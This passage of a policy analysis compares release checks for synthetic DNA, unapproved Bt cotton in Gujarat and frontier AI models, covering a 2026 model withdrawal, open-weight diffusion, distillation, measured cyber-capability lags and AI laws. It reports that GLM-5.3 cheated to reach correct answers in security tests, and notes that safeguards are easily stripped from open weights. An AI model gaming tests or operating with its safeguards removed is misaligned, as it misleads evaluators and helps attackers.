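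The new policy is stricter than the 2024 framework on benchtop machines. The framework asked manufacturers to build in a capability to screen, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The new policy requires machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. This requirement covers only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for the many already in use, but does not require it.

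Buyers also face penalties. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own labs, much like the gatekeepers that Kraakman described. Esvelt expects their biosafety officers to have a great deal of extra work.

The woman with the yeast can still buy from any supplier, because the policy does not cover privately funded labs, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Those that also serve customers the policy covers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but they don't have to. A later administration could also withdraw the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on money that Congress has not guaranteed. State law adds little. California's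 requirement applies only to the California State University system, according to the blog The Counterfactual.

Congress could pass a law that binds all suppliers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in January 2026.

| | White House policy of November 2026 | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
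| Private buyers | Outside the policy | Suppliers must screen their orders too |
| Orders split among suppliers | Screening starts at 50 letters, supplier by supplier | A shared system to detect split orders |
| Penalty | Loss of federal funding, and liability for false claims | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company |
| Legal position | In force in stages until October 2027 | Not enacted |

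The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write the detailed rules. A second bill, H.R. 10197, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). A narrower bill, H.R. 3029, would direct NIST to research better screening standards but would not require anyone to screen. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) listed it for a floor vote in the summer. NTI wants the sponsors of the two broader bills to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

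Support for mandatory synthesis screening is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter signed by American DNA manufacturers and the heads of several AI companies, whose models can assist with biological work. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to sign, because those that already screen compete with firms that avoid the expense. That does not make them wrong, though Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture by industry among the risks.

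American law would apply to foreign suppliers only when they sell to American buyers. Hopkins suggests that access to the American market could lead them to screen more widely. This is plausible for a company that sells internationally and wants a single procedure, but a company that sells only in its own country would have no such reason. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, however, are working on their own screening measures.

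### Insect-resistant cotton in Gujarat

A farmer can grow more seeds from the ones they have, while a buyer of synthetic DNA has to go back to the supplier for a new sequence.

In 2001 bollworms, caterpillars that feed on cotton, ruined much of the crop in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Fields planted with a hybrid called Navbharat 151 did much better than neighbouring fields. The seed company Mahyco, a partner of the American firm Monsanto, had spent years seeking approval for cotton with a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The gene makes the plant produce a protein that kills bollworms. Mahyco suspected that the thriving fields contained the same gene and alerted the national regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee. Tests that autumn confirmed that the Navbharat 151 plants carried the gene.

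Navbharat Seeds, a company in Ahmedabad, had been selling the seed as an ordinary hybrid. Reports at the time generally estimated that it was planted on about 10,000 hectares, less than one percent of the state's cotton land. Nobody had surveyed the fields, and the plants looked like any other cotton.

Indian rules from 1989 required approval to produce or use genetically engineered organisms, not just to sell them, so growing the cotton was covered. But the regulator had been examining the company that applied for approval, and it had no routine way to find others that were skipping the process. It learned of the unapproved cotton from a competitor, and only because a bad year for pests had made the difference from other cotton visible.

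The committee ordered the crop destroyed and the seed recovered. By then farmers had picked and sold much of the cotton, and the state government was reluctant to burn the fields of people who had mostly bought the seed in good faith, so the order went largely unenforced. The authorities did prosecute Navbharat, which they could locate.

In March 2002 the committee approved three of Mahyco's Bt hybrids, the first genetically modified crop that Indian farmers could lawfully grow. Some critics thought the illegal fields had forced the committee to approve them. The timing is consistent with that, but approval might have come in 2002 anyway, because Mahyco's application was already well advanced and the committee had asked in mid-2001 for another season of trials.

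Farmers kept planting unapproved seed after approved seed became available. Copying the seed took some skill because the first plants were hybrids. If a hybrid carries one copy of the Bt gene and a farmer saves its seed, about a quarter of the next generation will have no copy and no protection, and the rest will be uneven in other ways. But Gujarat had many experienced seed growers, who crossed Navbharat's plants with local cotton and sold the offspring. Approved seed cost about 1,600 rupees for a 450-gram packet, and the copies were much cheaper. By 2004, according to some estimates, unapproved Bt cotton covered more land than the approved kind. Its share fell later in the decade, after the committee had approved many more hybrids and state governments had forced down the price of approved seed. Both changes made approved seed more attractive, which probably did more to reduce the use of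 unapproved seed than the prosecution did.

The harm from skipping approval is hard to isolate. Approval required farmers to plant a strip of ordinary cotton, where insects without resistance could survive and breed with resistant ones. Buyers of unapproved seed had no such instruction. By 2010 Monsanto had confirmed that pink bollworms in parts of Gujarat were resistant to the original Bt protein. But many farmers with approved seed had not planted the strip either, so the resistance cannot be blamed entirely on unapproved seed.

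### Scoring home biology, DNA orders and cotton

The table lists DNA screening separately from the older American rules because the White House policy applies to a purchase that many home biologists also make.

| Question | Home genetic work under US funding and drug rules | DNA orders under the November 2026 policy | Bt cotton in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What event triggers the duty, and who answers for it? | Fails. Private work involves no grant and often no sale. | Partly. Funded buyers and their suppliers answer for each purchase, but private buyers do not. | Partly. Navbharat could answer for its sales, but the growers who copied its seed were too many to pursue. |
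| 2. Can people get the technology without that event? | Fails for simple work, which needs only a kit. Advanced work takes training. | Partly. Private buyers can choose a supplier that does not screen, and older machines have no check. | Fails. Unapproved seed was cheap, and local growers could multiply it. |
| 3. Can an authority see the event and act in time? | Fails. Officials rarely learn of private work. | Unknown. Suppliers can check before shipping, but the policy is not yet fully in force. | Fails. The regulator found out when the crop was in the fields. |
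| 4. Can anyone undo the release? | Partly. Most altered organisms stay in the lab, but nobody could recall one that spread. | Fails. A supplier cannot make a customer return DNA, so the check has to come first. | Fails. The order to destroy the crop achieved little, and the seed kept multiplying. |
| 5. Who is still covered, and do they cause the harm? | Unknown. Studies of community labs miss people who work alone. | Partly. Funded researchers are covered, but an attacker could buy privately. | Unknown. Growers of approved seed also skipped the precautions against resistance. |

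## How AI capability reaches users outside a release check

Nobody could recall the cotton seed in Gujarat once growers were multiplying it. Whether anyone can recall an AI model depends on who holds its weights. In June 2026, a government order led a company to switch off two of the most capable models for users everywhere. The next month, another company published a model's weights, so no government can switch that model off.

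### The June withdrawal and the July publication

The American company Anthropic hosts Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government directed it to cut off access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department had never used export-control law this way before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

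Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had a large financial interest in that argument. The Commerce Department let some trusted partners return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

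Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint. With one letter to the company, officials cut off hundreds of millions of people from two of its models without having to find any of them. The control was blunt because it applied to ordinary users as well as hostile intelligence agencies. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors remained available.

Some customers may have switched providers permanently. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the order taught foreign governments and businesses not to depend on American AI. They say it was no coincidence that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day. The US government's testers date that release to 16 June. Even on the later date, Z.ai can't have trained the model in the four days after the order, so the order can have influenced little beyond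 the timing and the advertising.

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). During the eleven days in between, Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 in that period and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Both governments therefore knew the release was coming and had evidence about the model, but they had no authority over a company in China. The Chinese government might have that authority, and Sharma reports that it is considering export controls on its laboratories' most advanced weights.

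Nobody, including Moonshot, has been able to withdraw K3 since 27 July. The Trump administration has considered sanctions and trade restrictions, which could cost Moonshot business but would not delete existing copies.

### Published weights

A rule on publishing weights works only if the law can reach the publisher. In August Z.ai delayed the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was voluntary, and no official in Washington or London could have imposed it.

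People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, as CAISI (2026) noted when it assessed GLM-5.2.

Many people use open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. That overstates their share of all AI use, because the figures exclude people who go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. They also exclude people who run private copies, and nobody can count those users.

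### Distillation

Distillation copies some of a hosted model's ability without access to its weights. A developer sends the model many questions, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. In March 2023, Stanford researchers led by Rohan Taori collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for under $500 and spent under $100 on computing to train a small Meta model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, performed about as well as the OpenAI model in the researchers' own blind comparison on simple requests.

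A release check on a hosted model does little to control a new model copied from it. Officials may have approved the hosted model together with its safeguards and monitoring, but these do not carry over to the copy. The copy may also face no check of its own if its developer is abroad or keeps it for internal use.

Only the company hosting a model is in a position to notice distillation, in which someone trains another model on that model's answers. The company has to tell a distiller from a busy customer, which is harder if the distiller spreads the questions over many accounts. Restricting a model to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026, leaves fewer accounts to hide among. Switching a model off, as in June, stops further questions, but the distiller keeps the answers already collected.

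How much of a model's ability distillation can transfer is disputed. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that unauthorised distillation does not reproduce a model's full performance, but lets foreign companies release, at a fraction of the cost, products that look comparable on selected tests. Outsiders can rarely check how much of a model's ability came from distillation, because the company will also have trained it on its own data. This makes it hard to say how much more slowly open-weight models would advance if distillation stopped.

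### Leaked and stolen weights

The small model that the Stanford researchers trained belonged to LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had not meant the public to have. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but they kept spreading.

Meta had in effect run its own release check by requiring an application form, and a leak by one recipient defeated it. The damage was modest because LLaMA was not very capable by later standards, and Meta published its successor openly that July. A leak of a model that a company had held back as too dangerous would matter much more. Theft could also be harder to detect than the LLaMA leak, because a thief who wants to use the weights has no reason to post them.

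### The falling cost of training

Someone without access to an existing model's weights can wait until training a comparable model becomes affordable. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls because computation gets cheaper and developers find methods that need less of it. More groups can then afford a model at that level, which they call the access effect. The richest developers also benefit because the same budget now buys them a better model, which they call the performance effect. This explains how the leaders can stay ahead while others reach the leaders' earlier level of ability.

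*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computation needed to predict text to a given standard about every eight months. At that pace, computation would halve six times in four years, so a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $1.6 million in 2028, even if chips got no cheaper. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate is old and measures text prediction rather than abilities such as breaking into computers.

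Published weights make this route cheaper still, because a developer can start from somebody else's model and pay only for the improvement. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 uses the same base as its GLM-5.2, with 700 billion parameters (weights), and the company attributes all the gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The score on a test of building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) rose from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, the business news site KrASIA reported from Z.ai's figures. Z.ai announced the two models about two months apart. It has skilled engineers and plenty of money, so an amateur could not expect the same result, but a rival company might.

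A fixed danger therefore comes within more people's reach every year, even if open-weight models never get any closer to the leaders.

### How UK AISI measured the lag

A check on hosted models still buys time if the same ability takes long enough to arrive by another route. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and in July 2026 it published its first measurement for hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

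The institute gave each model 70 short security tasks, from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that usually require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The researchers then found the hosted model with the closest success rate and measured the lag in months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

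The researchers also ran a longer test, "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, and they estimate it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. The headline figure is therefore a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months the institute had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

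V4-Pro doesn't quite fit the headline, because its lag on the simulated network was longer than seven months. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

The narrowing is also less certain than the two ranges suggest. Two models are a small sample, and the 2025 tests were internal. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, had used other people's data to put the general gap at four to eight months, and four to seven months is hardly a change from that. On the other hand, CAISI's own tests also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. CAISI placed it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability, a lag of six months rather than four.

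The study compared open-weight models with hosted ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. According to the study, its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

### What the testers found in Kimi K3

At first it seemed they would not, or at least not soon. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also asked the models to write working exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most severe outcome lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

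K3 was still an advance on GLM-5.2, which had stopped at step 11. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, which only four public hosted models had done before. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it access and told it to.

These results were preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run. They were also soon out of date as a measure of what open-weight models as a group could do. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's new model was strong at building complete exploits by itself, five months after Mythos Preview became the first to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a report from the research organisation Epoch AI supports their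 finding. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

### Why test scores may misstate the lag

Several findings suggest that open-weight models are further behind in practice than on tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought K3 showed signs of tuning to well-known tests at the expense of other work (Clark, in *Import AI 465*). When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model cheated to get some of its right answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). It also completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks, even when one success was enough to count an attack as completed, though no open-weight model had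 done better (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own office. The best hosted models handled the well-defined tasks, while the open-weight ones struggled even with those (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

The lag may also be shorter than measured. UK AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In the K3 assessment, testers ran the American models with safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. Someone planning a crime has to choose between a stronger model that may refuse and a weaker one that won't, and for them the lag could be close to zero.

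Price matters too, because an attacker can try repeatedly. At list prices, one full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. K3 succeeded in one run out of ten. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real company might well notice the failed attempts.

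The answer also depends on which ability the test measures. eWeek reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was about level with the leading American models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, scoring 54.4 percent against 78.0. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each test belongs to a particular era of AI, so no single set of tests can measure the gap over several years.

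A single measure of how far open-source models lag behind the frontier can mislead. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found that the lag on a popular index of general ability had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. But across 18 separate tests, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months.

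### Measurements from the end of 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, found that open-weight models lagged behind public hosted models. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the release of its weights and the first day a public hosted model had reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag | Counted up to |
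|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | Model's release |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months | Model's release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months | Model's release |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days | Publication of weights |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days | Publication of weights |
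| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days | Publication of weights |

The last column explains some of the disagreement. A model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the source of the GLM-5.3 figure, counts back from October, about eight weeks after the weights were due. Counting from the due date would give a lag of four to five months, much like GLM-5.2's. So the open-weight models seem to have kept up with the April jumps.

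Raschka's figures don't show a steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of task that models can handle, and observed that it resets with each round of releases. All these figures count from the day a hosted model became public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a government that learned of an ability while it was still private would have longer to prepare.

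The lag also differs by country, which matters for national rules. On 3 December, Ergo was the best American open-weight model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best from any country. An American check on publishing weights could have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo on 1 December, but Americans could already download a higher-scoring model that Moonshot had published four weeks earlier.

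## Which AI laws and proposals depend on a release event

The effect a check on publication can have also depends on which event lawmakers choose as the trigger. Some AI rules apply once a developer supplies a model, others once a company opens a service to the public or sends a file abroad. A few apply to any developer above a certain size.

The table gives each rule's trigger and shows whether the rule applies to open weights, internal use, developers abroad and copies that people already have. "On paper" means the law covers a developer but officials have few ways to make the developer comply.

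| Rule | Trigger | Open weights | Internal use | Foreign developers | Copies already out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing the model on the EU market | Yes, with fewer duties unless the model poses systemic risk | Partly | On paper | No |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Placing on the market, putting into service and, for banned practices, use | Only for high-risk, banned and transparency-rule cases | Yes, inside the EU | On paper | Partly, through duties on professional users |
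| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the Chinese public | Only when someone runs them as a public service | No | If they serve the Chinese public | Only in public services |
| California and New York, duties at deployment | Making a frontier model available to a third party | Yes | No | On paper | No |
| California, New York and Illinois, duties owed by size | Training a frontier model and earning enough revenue | Yes, if the developer is large | Partly | On paper | No |
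| US voluntary review | A planned release | Reportedly not | No | Only if they cooperate | No |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Unknown until the standards appear | Unknown until the standards appear | No, all six signatories are American | No |
| US control on weights, 2025 (dropped) | Exporting the weights of a closed model | No | Only if weights left the country | Mainly American ones | No |
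| US directive of June 2026 (ended) | Foreign nationals' access to two hosted models | No | Yes, by foreign staff | No | None existed |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Release outside the developer's custody | Yes | A duty without a working penalty | On paper | No |

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes on duties when it places the model on the market. A company that uses the model to build a system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, takes on separate duties when it places the system on the market or puts it into service.

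Publishing a model's weights is one way of placing it on the market under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads alongside cloud services and apps, and *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, mentions uploads to a public repository. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, however, a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and information on use, need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare it for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

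Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) reports in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that 97 percent of Chinese open-source models carry a permissive licence but only 12 percent disclose basic training data, and sees a clear gap between the 12 percent figure and the legal definition of open source. But Article 53 doesn't make the open-source exemption depend on disclosing training data. The 12 percent figure is more relevant to the training summary that every developer must provide, and it suggests that many aren't ready to do so.

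The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Recital 104, openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. This duty can begin during training, well before release. However, the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a developer that never intends to release a model could argue that it has nothing to notify.

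If someone modifies a published model, there may be no one responsible for the new version. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies the model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation, here 10²⁵ operations. Removing the safeguards takes far less, in some cases only minutes. The person who removes them does not become the modified model's provider, while the original developer answers for the version that still has them.

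The Act applies to providers wherever they are established, including outside the EU, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. If a developer excludes European use of its model and a company in Lyon builds a product on it anyway, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the Lyon company becomes the provider. It would then be responsible for a model it did not train and may not be able to document.

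Enforcing these duties abroad is harder. Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that Italians could still download the weights. Cerqueira Da Costa expects the same difficulty that data protection authorities had with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that has not paid about €100 million in fines from five European regulators. A developer with no office, assets or customers in Europe has little to lose. Cerqueira Da Costa also includes Qwen among the models beyond the EU's reach, but its Chinese maker, Alibaba, sells cloud services in Europe and presumably wants to keep doing so.

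Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of a hosted model can comply by switching it off, but the provider of an open-weight model can only take down its own download page. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act. Doing so will improve the documentation of those models but will not change copies already in use.

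The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Many of the changes simplify compliance, but the regulation also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A provider may not supply a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer also may not use any system for this purpose, even if its provider put reasonable safeguards in place.

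The ban on supply applies to what a system can do "without requiring significant technical modification", so a developer that publishes a well-protected model is probably not responsible for what others do after extensive retraining. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the regulation gives open-source releases as an example. The ban on use can apply to a copy the developer no longer controls. But the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people acting privately, so the ban would not cover a teenager who makes such images of a classmate at home, and the police would have to rely on criminal law.

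### China's filing rules and talks on overseas access

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, regulate services, not models. They apply when a provider offers generative AI to the Chinese public, and exclude research and internal tools (Hogue-Spears, 2026, *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*). A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm before it launches. By April 2025, 346 services had filed.

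A laboratory that only uploads weights does not seem to be offering a service, but any company that later uses those weights to build a public chatbot in China is offering one and has to file. The measures therefore deal with copied models better than a rule on publication could, because each new public service triggers the filing requirement again. They do not cover people who run a copy privately, or anyone outside China. The assessment focuses on content, including political content, so passing it reveals little about how well a model can break into computers. Hogue-Spears thinks the government could add tests of such abilities without a new legal theory.

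China has the best chance of stopping Chinese weights before publication. In the summer of 2026, its Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Hogue-Spears expects the government to prefer monitored access over downloads for a very dangerous model, but calls open-weight release the hardest decision, because giving weights away has been China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad.

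### State laws: what a developer owes at deployment and what it owes because of its size

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both concern "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared them with the EU AI Act and a federal bill and found their provisions on internal use nearly identical.

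Both laws define deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party, and both require the developer to publish a transparency report on the model first. Publishing weights makes a model available to everyone, so open-weight developers must publish a report too. The report gives outsiders information about the model, but the state does not have to approve the release.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have further duties that do not depend on a release. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, review it every year, and send the authorities a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. New York also requires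 large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit is due whether or not the company has released anything since the last one.

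Size is an imperfect trigger for these duties, however. A laboratory with revenue of $400 million must provide the report at release but not the framework or the quarterly summaries, even if its model is as capable as a larger company's. Revenue is an especially poor guide to how widely an open-weight model spreads, because the developer may be giving it away. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations will also cover fewer models of a given ability over time if developers keep finding ways to reach that ability with less computation.

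New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It could cover a Chinese model as soon as a firm in Manhattan runs it, but the state could not easily collect a fine from the developer.

### The federal review and the September accord

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 directing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the American cybersecurity agency) to design a voluntary review. Developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, and the director of the NSA would decide which models qualify. Hogue-Spears notes that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

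The administration has said little about how the review works. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The campaign defended the value of open models in general after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but doesn't see why that should exempt open models from testing.

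Meta shows how odd the exclusion is. It hosts one model, Muse Spark 1.1, and plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the reports are right, the government would review the version that Meta can switch off but not the one that nobody can recall. An official who wanted to review only one of them should choose the second. (The exclusion does not stop the government from testing open-weight models by other means, as CAISI did with Kimi K3.)

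The review is not entirely voluntary for American companies. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, then released it broadly on 9 July after more testing. A White House official said of the release that "no such permission is required or granted". But the government had just cut off a competitor's models, so OpenAI had good reason to wait. The threat of a cutoff depends on the developer having a hosted service to lose, so it would matter less to a developer that earns little from Americans and gives its model away.

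On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. The companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments apply to the company, so an auditor could in principle examine a model that the company never releases, or one whose weights it is about to publish. Whether auditors will do so depends on standards that have not yet been published, and breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself illegal.

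### Export law and the question of hosted access

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which mainly concerned chips but also controlled model weights. American companies would have needed a licence to send many foreign customers the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, as American export controls generally exempt published technology. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its coverage would have shrunk as open-weight models improved.

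A company would therefore have needed a licence to send a file to one customer in Brazil, but could have published the same file worldwide without one. The Commerce Department allowed this because it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at that time. The rule would still have made it harder to sell or transfer closed weights quietly, but it would not have slowed the spread of a model whose developer chose to publish the weights.

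Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before the main deadline, that it would rescind it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation.

Thirteen months later, the department used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two hosted models, although no weights had left Anthropic's servers. It has not published the directive or its legal basis. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, concludes that the directive most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to chip companies,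 but those letters concerned particular customers in China.

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether using a hosted model involves an export. Someone in Toronto who sends a question to a model in Virginia receives an answer, but not the weights or the code. In 2009 the department advised that selling computing power over the internet is a service, and that the provider is not exporting the software it runs.

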